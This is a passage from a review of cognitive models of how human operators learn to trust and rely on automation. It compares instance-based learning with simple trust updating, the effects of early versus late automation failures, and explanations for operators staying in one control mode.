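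In IBL, a memory of a warm batch of juice has a similarity of −1 to a cold batch. With a mismatch penalty of 1 and a temperature parameter of 0.354, that memory has 6 per cent of the weight for a cold batch that it would have for a warm one. After 20 batches, the operator puts the controller's probability of success at about 0.90 for a warm batch and 0.10 for a cold one.

The operator has to notice the temperature, though. If the memories didn't include it, they would give 0.34 before a warm batch and 0.66 before a cold one, because the latest batch always had the opposite result to the next one. The modeller decides which features the simulated operator stores, so such a model can learn only about conditions that the modeller thought of.

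### Searching with a fast but unreliable aid

In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation* (2020), Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues used IBL to model people searching aerial images for a target. Before each search, participants had to choose between two sources of help. An automated aid showed an arrow at once, but the arrow pointed to the target on only 70 per cent of trials and to a random place on the rest. The other source, presented as a human commander, was always right but took five seconds to produce an arrow. Participants could follow an arrow or search without it. A wrong arrow disappeared when they reached the place it pointed to, and they could then call the commander.

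The automated aid failed if the data it was using were more than 24 hours old or came from only one sensor. The data were 1 to 36 hours old and came from one to three sensors. Participants used four displays, which showed the age alone, the number of sensors alone, both as text, or both as a graphic. When a display showed only one cue, the aid could still fail because of the other. Each of the 16 participants completed 143 trials with each display, or 572 in all.

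The simulated operator estimates how long the search would take with each source and picks the faster one. It then estimates whether the arrow will be right, and follows it if so. Afterwards it stores the cues, the choice, whether the aid was reliable and how long the search took. All parameters have ACT-R's default values, including a decay of 0.5, noise of 0.25 and a mismatch penalty of 1. The model has no separate variable for trust.

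A simulated operator with an empty memory could not make a first choice, so Blaha and colleagues supplied three memories:

| Situation | Source chosen | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three sensors, data 1 hour old | Automated aid | Reliable, 3 seconds |
| One sensor, data 36 hours old | Automated aid | Unreliable, 15 seconds |
| Two sensors, data of medium age | Commander | Reliable, 8 seconds |

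They argue that participants could have gained similar knowledge from the instructions and a few practice trials. But this knowledge is a considerable head start, as the first decision shows. This example assumes that the temperature is 0.354, that all memories are equally active, and that only memories of a given source count towards its estimate. If the data are 6 hours old and come from three sensors, the first memory dominates and the automated aid has an expected search time of 3.1 seconds, so the operator chooses it over the commander. If the data are 30 hours old and come from one sensor, the aid's expected time is 14.9 seconds and the operator chooses the commander.

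So the starting memories give the simulated operator the right direction for each cue but the wrong cut-offs. With two sensors, it would at first use the aid only for data up to 16 hours old, although the aid worked for data up to 24 hours old. With three, it would use the aid for data up to 33 hours old, including many cases in which the aid would fail. Blaha and colleagues do not report how well the model performs without the starting memories, or with less informative ones.

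### Matches and misses

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) gives the results of 20 runs of the model with each display. The third column shows how often the automated aid was reliable when the simulated operator chose it. The fourth shows how often the aid would have failed when the operator chose the commander instead. An operator who ignored the cues would score about 0.70 in the third column and 0.30 in the fourth.

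| Cues on display | Chose automated aid | Aid reliable when chosen | Aid unreliable when avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 72% | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Number of sensors | 67% | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Both, as text | 82% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Both, as a graphic | 82% | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The third column closely matched people's averages for every display. The fourth column matched people's results when both cues were visible. With one cue, people were better than the model at judging when to avoid the aid. The automated aid would have worked about half the times the simulated operator called the commander.

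Even with both cues, the simulated operator chose the aid on about half the trials on which it would fail. The operator chose the aid on 82 per cent of trials, and the aid was right on 82 per cent of those, so the operator must have chosen it when it was wrong on about 15 per cent of all trials. The aid was unreliable on 30 per cent of all trials. People with the same averages must have made this mistake about as often, although the cues they saw were enough to predict every failure.

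Blending could explain such errors. The aid stopped working abruptly once the data were more than 24 hours old, but similarity changes gradually. If the data are 25 hours old, a memory of success with 24-hour-old data still has 92 per cent of the weight of an equally active memory that matches exactly. The simulated operator therefore applies its good experience to conditions where the aid no longer works. People may do the same, or they may have made the mistake for another reason, such as disliking the five-second wait.

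Blaha and colleagues suggest that the model did worse than people when only one cue was visible because it started afresh with each display. Participants used all four displays in random order and could apply what they had learned from one to the next. Lebiere and colleagues later simulated this transfer. After a session with both cues, the model's score for avoiding the aid rose from about 0.47 to 0.65 when only age was visible, and from 0.49 to 0.74 when only the number of sensors was visible. With random orders, about two-thirds of participants would have used the two-cue display before any particular one-cue display, so transfer could explain much of the gap.

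People may also have learned the rule "one sensor means failure." It is easy to discover and remember, and they were best at avoiding the aid when they saw only the number of sensors. The IBL operator has no such rule. When there is one sensor, a memory of success with two sensors still has a quarter of the weight of an equally active memory of failure with one. Data from each participant's first display would separate the two explanations, because participants had nothing to transfer from earlier displays.

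The results for the second decision, whether to follow the arrow, are harder to interpret. Lebiere and colleagues report that with both cues, the automated arrows that the model followed were right 72 per cent of the time, and the ones it ignored were wrong 30 per cent of the time. But 82 per cent of all the arrows it had asked for were right, so the model would have done better to follow every one. The figures are also difficult to reconcile. If arrows were right 72 per cent of the time when followed and 70 per cent when ignored, the overall rate should lie between 70 and 72 per cent. Averaging over very different runs might explain this. Blaha and colleagues claim only a qualitative match for this stage.

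### An estimate of reliability

At the end of each condition, participants rated how often the automated aid had been correct. Blaha and colleagues obtained a similar estimate from the model by blending its memories without specifying any cues.

| Cues on display | People's average rating | Model's average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Number of sensors | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Both, as text | 0.82 | 0.80 |
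| Both, as a graphic | 0.80 | 0.81 |

People and the model both overestimated the aid's reliability, which was 70 per cent. The model probably did so because its simulated operator mostly used the aid when the cues were good, and so saw a better than average sample of its work. The model's estimates are close to the success rate on the trials where the operator chose the aid, between 77 and 82 per cent. An operator can therefore overrate the automation even with an accurate memory of past trials.

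Blaha and colleagues did not fit the model to these ratings, which makes the agreement more impressive. But the agreement is not strong evidence that people draw on remembered episodes, because simple trust updating, applied to the trials on which the operator chose the aid, would also settle near the success rate on those trials. The model does less well on a harder test, the difference between displays. People's ratings averaged 6 or 7 points higher with two cues than with one, while the model's estimates were only 2 points higher.

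The choices provide better evidence, because both people and the model learned to use the aid with three sensors and avoid it with one, a pattern that a single trust value cannot produce. However, Blaha and colleagues did not compare the model with any alternative. A model with separate trust values for different cues might predict the same choices without storing any episodes.

### Does averaging memories beat a running average?

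*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* by Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) compares memory-based models with simple updating, but it models judgments of reliability, not reliance. The researchers reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with help from an automated adviser. After every classification, the students learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated the probability that it would be right next time. In most conditions, the adviser's reliability changed without warning, in one case from 90 per cent to 30 and back.

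The best model overall was a variant of simple trust updating with two learning rates. The simulated operator keeps a slow and a fast running average, and reports the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold, when it switches to the fast one. Allowing for its extra parameters, this model fit the judgments best in seven of the eight conditions. The ordinary version did fairly well but could not fit both the strong effect of the latest outcome and the slower effect of the adviser's long-term reliability.

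Three memory models did worse overall. In the first, each judgment depends on a single remembered outcome, usually a recent one. In the second, the operator recalls either the latest outcome or the average of all earlier ones. The third, which fitted very badly, searches for earlier points that followed the same run of adviser successes and failures as the current one.

None of these is the blending model. Strickland and colleagues point out that if people averaged many sampled memories instead of recalling one, the first memory model would give almost the same predictions as simple updating. Blending averages every memory, with weights that give the latest outcome a large effect and let the influence of older ones fade slowly. A single learning rate could not produce this combination, so blending might have fitted well. The experiments also could not show the main advantage of IBL, because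 the adviser's errors were unrelated to the ships' features.

The best model also varied widely between participants. It was clear which model was best for 83 per cent of them, and among these, the share best described by a model with no learning ranged from 4 to 47 per cent, depending on the condition. A group average like those in the aided-search experiment could therefore combine several ways of learning.

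### Train dispatchers and advice from AI

In *Toward Adaptive Trust Management for Human-Automation Teaming*, Dong, Fang and colleagues (2022) designed an IBL model of dispatchers on a driverless metro. In their simulated task, a decision support system advises whether an abnormal signal is dangerous, but it can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. The dispatcher decides whether to trust the advice while also planning routes and listening to messages.

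Each instance records whether the system gave a warning, how large the possible reward and penalty were, whether the dispatcher trusted the advice, and how many points resulted. Unlike EDFT, the model therefore includes the stakes, so a dispatcher could learn to accept advice when the penalty for an error is small and reject it when the penalty is large.

Dong and colleagues use the same default decay, noise and mismatch penalty as Blaha and colleagues, but set the temperature to 1.0. In the example of four successes and a failure, expected reliability would then be 0.69 instead of 0.45. After five more successes, it would be 0.92 instead of 0.96. Their dispatcher would react less to a single error and stay closer to the overall success rate. Data from real dispatchers could show which temperature is better, but the paper reports none. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a 2025 review, still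 describes the model as lacking validation.

No IBL model of how people accept or reject advice from current AI systems seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though researchers have modelled related tasks. *CoAX* (2026) uses IBL to represent how people understand explanations of an AI system's output. The simulated user compares a new case with remembered ones and predicts its label from those that are most similar and most available in memory. Extensions to the model cover different ways of reasoning about the explanation. A model of reliance would also need the outcomes of past decisions to accept or reject the system's answer.

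Rebecca von Engelhardt and colleagues came closer to modeling the reliance decision itself, in work listed in MathPsych's *ICCM I* (2025). People cooked a four-step recipe while a robot made suggestions that varied in usefulness. An ACT-R model closely approximated how long people took, and it adapted to how useful the suggestions were. The model also uses memory, but for the person's current goals, and it simulates how people switch tasks when a suggestion interrupts them.

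## Does it matter when the automation fails?

An operator may treat a controller that fails three times on its first day very differently from one that fails three times on its last day, even if their overall records are the same. Simple trust updating gives the latest outcomes the most weight, so late failures should reduce current trust the most. In IBL, the effect of a failure also depends on how many successes the operator has already stored.

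Lebiere and colleagues explored this with their aided-search model, in which a simulated operator chooses between a fast but unreliable automated aid and a slow but accurate human commander. They asked how an attacker with limited means could most disrupt the operator's use of the aid. Each attack made the aid point to the wrong place without changing the cues on the display. They did not run the experiment with people, so the results are predictions.

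### Extra failures, early or spread out

In one simulation, extra failures could occur at any time. Whenever the operator chose the aid and it would have been right, there was a 10 per cent chance that it failed instead. This added about ten failures to a session of 143 trials and lowered the aid's reliability from 70 to about 63 per cent. In another simulation, the extra failures came only in the first third of the session, and the chance of each was raised to 30 per cent to keep the total similar. Lebiere and colleagues also tried making the aid unusually reliable at the start, and making the commander unreliable at the start. The table gives the percentage of trials on which the operator chose the commander.

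| Change | Age of data shown | Number of sensors shown | Both shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| Aid fails more, throughout | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| Aid fails more, first third only | 49% | 49% | 34% |
| Aid fails less, first third only | 16% | 22% | 13% |
| Commander fails, first third only | 10% | 15% | 10% |

Early failures reduced the operator's use of the aid more than failures at the same rate spread over the session. The operator probably also experienced fewer of them, because an attack could succeed only when the operator chose the aid. Failures in the middle third had about the same effect as spread-out ones, so bunching failures together was not enough to reduce use further.

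Some of the avoidance must have outlasted the early failures. When the display showed only the age of the data, early failures raised use of the commander by 21 percentage points over the whole session. If the whole increase had come in the first third, the operator would have chosen the commander on about 91 per cent of those trials and encountered very few of the extra failures.

An early failure does so much harm because the operator remembers few successes to offset it. Suppose the aid succeeds every time until it fails once. The table gives the reliability that the operator expects immediately after the failure, after three more successes, and after ten trials in which the operator did not use the aid. It uses the same decay and temperature as the earlier IBL examples, and leaves out noise and starting memories.

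| Failure occurs on | Immediately after | After three successes | After ten trials without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2nd trial | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| 5th trial | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 20th trial | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

If the operator keeps using the aid, the timing of the failure hardly matters after three more trials. But an operator who expects the aid to work only 27 per cent of the time will probably stop using it, and so will store no new successes in memory. Early failures therefore have a lasting effect in this model mainly because they lead the operator to avoid the aid.

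Simple trust updating could give a similar result. Suppose trust starts at 0.5, a is 0.2, and the operator uses the aid only while trust is at least 0.5. A failure on the second trial lowers trust to 0.48, and the operator stops using the aid. A failure on the twentieth trial lowers it only to 0.79, and the operator keeps using the aid. Lebiere and colleagues did not simulate such a rule, so their result does not show that people must remember individual episodes for early failures to matter more.

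The last row of the first table shows how much the alternative matters. When the commander was unreliable at the start, the operator went on to choose the aid on between 85 and 90 per cent of trials, even though the aid was no better than before. The operator also used the aid more when it started unusually well, including on trials where it would fail.

The paper is inconsistent about how early failures affect the operator's estimate of the aid's reliability. According to the text, the estimates fell significantly with all four displays, but the published figures show slight rises, for example from 0.77 to 0.82 when only age was visible. The higher figures are plausible because the estimates come from the end of the session, when the early failures have faded, and because an operator who uses the aid more selectively sees a better sample of its work. If the figures are correct, an operator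 can avoid an aid more often while rating it slightly higher, so a questionnaire at the end of a session could miss the effect.

### Moving to a different display

An attacker or a designer could also change which cues the operator sees. Lebiere and colleagues simulated operators who switched displays after one session. After the switch, memories from both sessions compete. The old ones dominate at first because there are more of them, but the new ones take over as they accumulate and the old ones decay.

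Operators who had trained with a single cue did slightly worse when both cues became visible. On trials where the aid would fail, they chose it almost 60 per cent of the time, compared with about half for operators without that training. The disadvantage was greater after training with the age of the data than after training with the number of sensors.

Training with both cues had the opposite effect. When one cue then disappeared, operators used the aid more than untrained operators did (85 instead of 72 per cent of trials with age alone, and 82 instead of 67 with sensors alone), and they called the commander at better moments. Wrong choices, calculated from these figures and the model's accuracy scores, fell from about 31 per cent of trials to 25 with age alone and 22 with sensors alone. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary calls to the commander, while choices of the aid when it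 was about to fail rose by about 3 percentage points. In a task where following bad advice is much worse than waiting five seconds, the same training could do harm.

Lebiere and colleagues also extended the second part to three sessions and reported lasting benefits from the earlier training. For operators who moved from one cue to two, the share of commander calls made when the aid would have failed was 0.93, compared with 0.81 in the baseline. But the baseline operators had only one session with both cues, so the extra practice could explain the difference. A fair comparison would give another group the same amount of practice with both cues throughout.

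The original experiment showed its displays in random order, so its data could provide a first test with people, although with 16 participants the test would detect only a large effect.

### What people learn when they see every outcome

In the ship-classification experiments that Strickland and colleagues reanalysed, students found out whether the automated adviser had been right even when they had rejected its advice. The results therefore show how the timing of failures affects judgments of reliability when people still get feedback on advice they reject. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) reported some of the data in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*.

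In one experiment, the adviser was right about 90 per cent of the first 40 ships for one group and 60 per cent for another, then 75 per cent of the next 80 for both. In another, reliability switched between 95 and 55 per cent every 40 ships for two groups, one starting high and the other low, and stayed at 75 per cent for a third. In the last experiment, the adviser was 90 per cent reliable except for a spell of 40 ships, when its reliability fell to 70, 50 or 30 per cent. The students' average estimates followed these changes with a lag. The response slider returned to 50 per cent before every judgment, which may have pulled estimates towards the middle.

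One of the models that Strickland and colleagues fitted is a Bayesian model of someone who believes that the adviser has a single, fixed reliability. In this model, every outcome counts equally, regardless of when it occurs. Among participants for whom one model was clearly best, this model was best for no more than 9 per cent in any condition, so the order of outcomes evidently mattered to nearly everyone who was learning.

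The winning model, the version of simple updating with a slow and a fast running average, gives more weight to recent outcomes. In this model, a run of failures lowers an operator's reported estimate sharply but briefly. In the group with the largest drop in reliability, the average fitted learning rates were 0.04 and 0.31, and participants switched to the fast average when the two averages differed by more than 0.29. If an operator with those values starts with both averages at 0.90, one failure lowers the reported estimate only to 0.86. A second failure in a row triggers the switch to the fast average, and the estimate drops to 0.43. After one success, the operator returns to the slow average and reports 0.84.

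First impressions also fade, but more slowly. In the experiment that began with 90 or 60 per cent reliability, the slow learning rate averaged 0.03. With that rate and the fitted starting points, the two groups' slow averages would be about 27 percentage points apart after the first 40 ships. The gap would shrink to 8 points after another 40 ships and to 2 by the end. The IBL example gives the same pattern when the operator keeps using the aid, though recovery from a single failure is much faster in IBL.

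The memory model that searches for earlier runs like the latest one fitted badly, partly because each block of ships in the experiments contained a fixed number of correct answers. This made a success slightly less likely after another success. An operator who learned from such sequences would not become more confident after a success, but the participants did.

No single model best describes most people. Among participants with a clear best model, the two-speed rule fit best for 17 to 48 per cent, depending on the condition. In another model, people keep their estimate until the evidence against it is strong, then disregard everything before the point at which they think the adviser changed. This model fit best for 37 per cent of those whose adviser alternated between high and low reliability, starting high, but only 4 per cent of those whose adviser's reliability never changed. For people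 who learn this way, an early failure may have no influence once they have noticed a change.

### Early and late errors in other experiments

Experiments that vary the timing of errors and measure reliance mostly find that early errors reduce reliance more than late ones. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments in which a large error by a predictive algorithm caused a substantial and persistent fall in reliance if it came soon after people began using the algorithm, but a smaller, temporary fall if it came late. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) asked 208 people to judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Reliance fell significantly after an early error but not after a late one. Ortner (2024) found that people playing rock–paper–scissors made too little use of an algorithm's recommendations, particularly after early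 errors.

The effect of an early error did not always last. Reliance recovered in Kahr and colleagues' study, where every case came with advice that participants could not avoid seeing. In *When Algorithms Err*, the timing of an error did not matter when people had more control over how to use the predictions. Perhaps they kept consulting the algorithm instead of abandoning it, which would fit the avoidance explanation, but the experiments were not designed to test this.

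He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) offer less direct evidence in *To Err Is AI!*. They asked people to examine an AI system's performance critically, hoping this would help them rely on it appropriately. Instead, the 234 participants relied on it less, possibly because they saw its weaknesses early. The study did not compare early with late exposure to those weaknesses.

Ratings of trust can show the opposite pattern. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images each, classified by an AI system. The system made either no errors or one error, which came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Participants imagined either assessing military threats or moderating social media. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe error came last. In pairwise comparisons, only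 the military setting showed a clear effect. Averaged over mild and severe errors, trust was only slightly higher after an error at the beginning (3.11) than after one at the end (3.01).

Participants gave these ratings after the last image, so those who had just seen an error had no chance to regain trust. Both simple updating and IBL predict lower trust when the error comes last. With 14 outcomes and one failure, the IBL example gives an expected reliability of 0.99 if the failure came first and 0.55 if it came last. Simple updating, with a = 0.2 and a starting trust of 0.5, gives 0.97 and 0.78. A single rating at the end therefore can't show which kind of learning people use. It also can't show whether they would have stopped using the classifier after an early error, because everyone had to view all 14 images.

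Errors can also affect trust and reliance differently within one experiment. Kahr and colleagues found that trust fell after both early and late errors, but only early errors reduced reliance.

First impressions also depend on whether people can recognise an error. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) compared people who saw a system's errors first with people who saw its correct answers first. The order affected trust only among those who knew the subject. Five participants said their trust had fallen over time, even though the system had become more accurate. A rule that simply raises trust after each success cannot explain this unless those participants failed to notice the improvement or no longer cared about it.

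### Which predictions have been tested?

Experiments with people reasonably support the prediction that early failures reduce reliance most, although none of them used the aided-search task. The prediction that bunched failures in the middle of a session act like scattered ones seems weaker. Wang, Lu and colleagues gave people an automatic system for recognising CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to keep out bots. The system made a run of errors early, in the middle, late or not at all, and its average reliability was the same in each case. Runs of errors lowered overall trust, and trust was significantly lower after a late run than with no run. The study measured trust, while the model predicted choices, so the two results do not strictly conflict. Lebiere and colleagues also did not simulate failures in the last third of a session, where the strongest effect on trust appeared.

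People may pay less attention to the circumstances of errors than an IBL model would suggest. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people used an AI tool less after seeing more errors, but whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference to how much they used it. Difficulty did have some effect on how well they expected the tool to perform. Simple updating, which counts errors and ignores where they occurred, would predict the result for reliance. In an IBL model, an operator who stored the difficulty of each task would become wary mainly of tasks like those on which the tool had failed.

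The effects of changing displays, and of a commander who is unreliable at first, appear untested on people. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared IBL with simple updating on the same record of early and late failures. Such a study could have an aid fail once, on either the second or the twentieth trial, and show half of the participants how the aid would have done whenever they chose not to use it. If avoidance explains the lasting effect of early failures, that effect should be much weaker in the half who see every result. In the other half, only IBL predicts that some of those who stopped using the aid after a late failure will gradually return to it.

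## Why do people stay with the mode they are in?

After a technician repairs the controller, an operator may keep working by hand for any of four reasons. The operator's trust may still lag behind the controller's performance. Trust may have recovered, but not enough to make the operator switch. The operator may be unable to see that the controller works again. Or the operator may be repeating the last choice regardless of its outcome.

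Researchers use the word "inertia" for more than one of these explanations. Gao and Lee use it to mean that trust and reliance lag behind a change in the automation. Dutt and Gonzalez (2012), in *The role of inertia in modeling decisions from experience with instance-based learning*, use it to mean the tendency to repeat a decision regardless of its outcome. The table shows which explanations each model contains.

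| Model | Trust, or its equivalent, changes slowly | Threshold for switching | Unused mode gives no evidence | Last choice repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple trust updating | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lee and Moray's equation for use | Yes, in the ratings it uses | No | No | Yes, through previous use |
| EDFT | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the mode is mode-dependent | No |
| Morita and colleagues' ACT-R model | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
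| Blaha and colleagues' IBL model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Dutt and Gonzalez's IBL model with repetition | Yes, but only slightly | No | Yes | Yes |

The ACT-R model has only a partial threshold. Its gate does not require a clear difference between trust and self-confidence, but a low utility for the switching rule can delay a change of mode much as a threshold would.

EDFT contains three of the four explanations, so even when its simulated operators return to a repaired controller as slowly as people do, the match does not show which of the three causes the delay in people.

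### How avoidance protects a false belief

People correct beliefs that are too favourable more often than beliefs that are too unfavourable, an asymmetry that *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) describes. Someone who has an unusually good first meal at a restaurant goes back and finds out that the food is ordinary, but someone who has a bad first meal may never go back and so never learn whether it was typical. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that this bias follows from repeating whatever has worked. It can make people look averse to risk or change even if they are not.

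For example, suppose 100 operators each try a controller twice, then keep using it only while its average success rate so far is above 60 per cent, which is their own success rate by hand. The controller actually succeeds 70 per cent of the time. After two trials, 49 operators will typically have seen two successes, 42 will have seen one and 9 will have seen none. The 51 who saw a failure stop using the controller, so they get no further results to correct their estimates of its success rate, which stay at 50 per cent or 0. The 49 who continue start with an estimate of 100 per cent, which further trials bring down.

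Even if all 49 end with the correct belief of 0.7, the average belief in the whole group is only 0.55. More than half the operators have given up the better mode, although none of them misread or forgot anything. The bias comes from the sample of outcomes they saw, a source that *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) distinguishes from psychological biases. If a display showed every operator how the controller was doing, all 100 beliefs would approach 0.7.

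Denrell and March found that the bias works against options that are risky or new, and a recently installed controller may be both. They also found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias. So trust that changes slowly, which delays an operator's response to a repair, can also keep the operator from giving up on good automation. In the earlier example of simple trust updating, a single failure made the operator leave for good. If a were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the same failure would lower trust only from 0.8 to 0.72, still above the cut-off of 0.7, and the operator would stay to see the next success. However, an operator who learns more slowly also takes longer to abandon a controller that really has broken down.

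IBL models usually include this bias because they store an outcome only for the option the simulated person chose. *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind* describes such a model of people playing a game, which adds no imagined result for the action not taken, and notes that this omission can lead to risk aversion. In the IBL models of reliance, the bias can weaken as memories age.

### A rule for repeating the last choice

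The IBL model with repetition adds one step before the comparison of blended values. On each trial after the first, the model draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the parameter pInertia, the simulated person repeats the previous choice without consulting memory. Otherwise, they choose the option with the higher blended value.

Dutt and Gonzalez compared models with and without this step on data from the Technion Prediction Tournament, a 2008 competition between models of choice. On each of 100 trials, participants pressed one of two unlabelled buttons and saw only what that button paid. One button always paid the same amount, and the other paid a high or low amount by chance. Dutt and Gonzalez fitted the models to 60 problems, with 20 people's choices for each, and then tested them on 60 new problems with different participants.

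The best value of pInertia was 0.62. In the table, error is the mean squared difference between the model's and the participants' average rates for each problem. The correlation measures how well the model matched changes in the rate from trial to trial.

| Measure | Without repetition | With repetition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted problems, risky choices: error (correlation) | 0.016 (0.94) | 0.008 (0.92) |
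| Fitted problems, switches: error (correlation) | 0.005 (0.95) | 0.003 (0.85) |
| New problems, risky choices: error (correlation) | 0.022 (0.96) | 0.007 (0.94) |
| New problems, switches: error (correlation) | 0.011 (0.96) | 0.003 (0.87) |

On the new problems, the model's switching rate was typically off by about 10 percentage points without repetition and 5 with it. On the fitted problems, repetition reduced the model's errors for any value of pInertia between about 0.05 and 0.9.

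However, the comparison on new problems may be unfair to the model without repetition. According to the paper, both models used a decay of 6.71 and noise of 1.40, the best settings for the model with repetition. The model without repetition had fitted best with a decay of 8.31 and noise of 1.26. If it really ran with the other model's settings, part of its extra error comes from those settings rather than from the lack of repetition.

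Repetition also made the model worse at following how people's behaviour changed over time. On the new problems, people switched buttons about 85 per cent of the time at first, then much less as they gained experience. A simulated person who repeats 62 per cent of choices automatically can't switch more than 38 per cent of the time, even at the start. Dutt and Gonzalez suggest that a model might do better if its chance of repeating rose as outcomes became less surprising, but they did not test one here.

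The fitted decay is also far from ACT-R's default of 0.5. Without noise, a memory two trials old has less than a tenth of the weight of one from the last trial, compared with more than a third in the earlier IBL examples. The simulated person therefore forgets almost everything except the latest outcomes, and the repetition rule accounts for most of the tendency to stay in the same mode. A model with slower forgetting might need less repetition to produce the same behaviour.

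A high rate of repeated choices may reflect a steady preference for one option rather than a tendency to copy the last choice. Dutt and Gonzalez cite a finding by Ido Erev and colleagues that people repeated their choice on 75 per cent of trials but chose the option with the better last outcome on only 67.4 per cent. People therefore stayed with an option that had just done worse on at least 7.6 per cent of trials. Someone who picks their preferred option 85 per cent of the time, independently on each trial, will also repeat their choice about 75 per cent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). They will often stay with that option after a bad outcome, even though their last choice has no effect on their next one.

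### Tests that separate the explanations

If operators switch modes late only because their trust changes slowly, the delay will appear in their ratings. For example, if capability rises steadily and trust follows it by simple updating with a = 0.2, trust on any trial will equal the capability of four trials earlier. The operator will switch late, but as soon as rated trust exceeds rated self-confidence. If the operator still hasn't switched after that point, something other than slow trust is delaying the switch.

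People may stay with the mode they are in because they switch only when the difference between trust and self-confidence reaches a threshold. An experimenter could gradually lower the automation's capability and then raise it again, recording trust minus self-confidence each time the operator changes mode. With a threshold of 0.27 and no noise, the operator leaves the automation when the difference is −0.27 and returns when it is +0.27, a gap of 0.54.

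Repetition also produces a gap between the points of leaving and returning to a mode, but its size depends on how fast conditions change. With pInertia at 0.62, an operator whose preference has switched repeats the old choice an average of 1.6 times before acting on the new preference. The resulting gap is about 0.33 if the difference between trust and self-confidence changes by 0.1 per choice, but only 0.03 if it changes by 0.01. The gap caused by a threshold is 0.54 at both speeds, although noise would narrow it somewhat in a slow experiment because preference would have more chances to cross the threshold early.

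Observing an operator over more choices also helps to distinguish repetition from a threshold. If the other mode has a small but steady advantage, an operator who merely repeats choices has a 9 per cent chance of still being in the old mode after five choices, and a less than 1 per cent chance after ten. A threshold larger than the advantage could keep the operator there indefinitely.

These figures are numbers of choices, not minutes, and an operator running a plant does not choose at fixed intervals. Repeating a choice 1.6 times takes about six and a half minutes if the operator reconsiders every four minutes, but less than two seconds if the operator reconsiders every second. A model of reliance with a repetition rule would therefore need an account of when people reconsider which mode to use.

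Another test is to start each trial in a mode picked at random. An operator with a threshold for switching and only a weak preference stays in that mode, while an operator who repeats past choices returns to the mode they last chose themselves.

A different manipulation, displaying how the idle automation would be performing, can test whether missing evidence delays the return to automation. In the earlier EDFT example without noise, this display shortened the return to a repaired controller from 157 updates to 5. It should make much less difference if a threshold or a habit of repeating past choices slows the return. Missing evidence delays only the return, because an operator using a failing controller can see it fail. A comparison group could see an equally prominent display without performance information, to check whether the display works merely by reminding people of the automation.

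### What the data on switching show

People are clearly sometimes slow to learn how reliable an adviser is. In the ship-classification experiments that Strickland and colleagues reanalysed, people saw on every trial whether the adviser was right, yet their estimates of its reliability still lagged behind its actual reliability. Missing evidence cannot explain this lag, and neither can a reluctance to change mode, because the lag was in their estimates.

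But slow trust doesn't explain everything. Lee and Moray's equation needed a term for previous use even though it already included rated trust and self-confidence. A threshold or repetition could explain that term, whereas the ratings should already reflect slow trust and missing evidence. Kahr and colleagues found that late errors lowered trust but not reliance. That would fit repetition, and it also fits a threshold, since trust could fall without falling far enough to change what people did.

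The pasteurizer experiment behind EDFT can't separate these two explanations, even though the model fitted very badly without its threshold. Every trial restarted on automatic, so operators who ran a whole trial by hand must have taken over near its beginning, either because they still strongly preferred manual control or because they were repeating what they had done on the previous trial. Their ratings might help to show which, if many of them took over when their trust and self-confidence were nearly equal.

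In the button-pressing task, participants saw only the outcome of the button they pressed, so they may have stayed with it because they lacked evidence about the other button or because they tended to repeat their choices. Dutt and Gonzalez cite work by Guido Biele and colleagues in which people tended to repeat a choice even when the other option would have paid more. That finding makes missing evidence a less likely explanation, but a single better result for the other option need not outweigh a preference built up over many trials.

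People may also stay in a mode because switching carries a penalty. *The effect of switching costs on choice-inertia and its consequences* reports an experiment in which people made 50 choices between options and were charged 0, 10 or 20 points for switching. They appeared to stay with the same option more often when the charge was higher, when the options differed more in value, and as they gained experience. Staying with a clearly better option is good judgment, so a high rate of staying is evidence of bias only if the other option is at least as good.

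A threshold can also make sense when switching itself carries a penalty. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives rules for when control should pass between a person and an autonomous system under such a penalty. A small advantage for the other controller doesn't justify a switch, though a more attentive person, who is readier to intervene, takes over for a smaller advantage. These are mathematical results, not observations of people, but they show why an experiment should measure or control the effort of switching before treating a threshold as a feature of the operator's mind.

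Jeevanandam and Jain's 2025 driving model matched most drivers' choices of mode well without a separate threshold for returning or a repetition rule. But the automation never made an error, so drivers never had to decide whether to return to it after a failure, the decision on which the explanations differ most.

Longer use can make people more consistent even when the automation doesn't change. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students 100 ten-second trials in which they tracked a moving circle while also looking for threats in photographs. An automated aid announced "danger" or "safe", and was correct in 70 per cent of its "danger" announcements and 84 per cent of its "safe" ones. Students could check the photographs themselves, but only by leaving the tracking display. The table counts the students who followed the aid without checking more than 90 per cent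 or less than 10 per cent of the time.

| Behaviour | First 25 trials | Last 25 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly always followed alarms without checking | 4 | 16 |
| Almost never followed alarms without checking | 19 | 15 |
| Nearly always accepted "safe" without checking | 8 | 20 |
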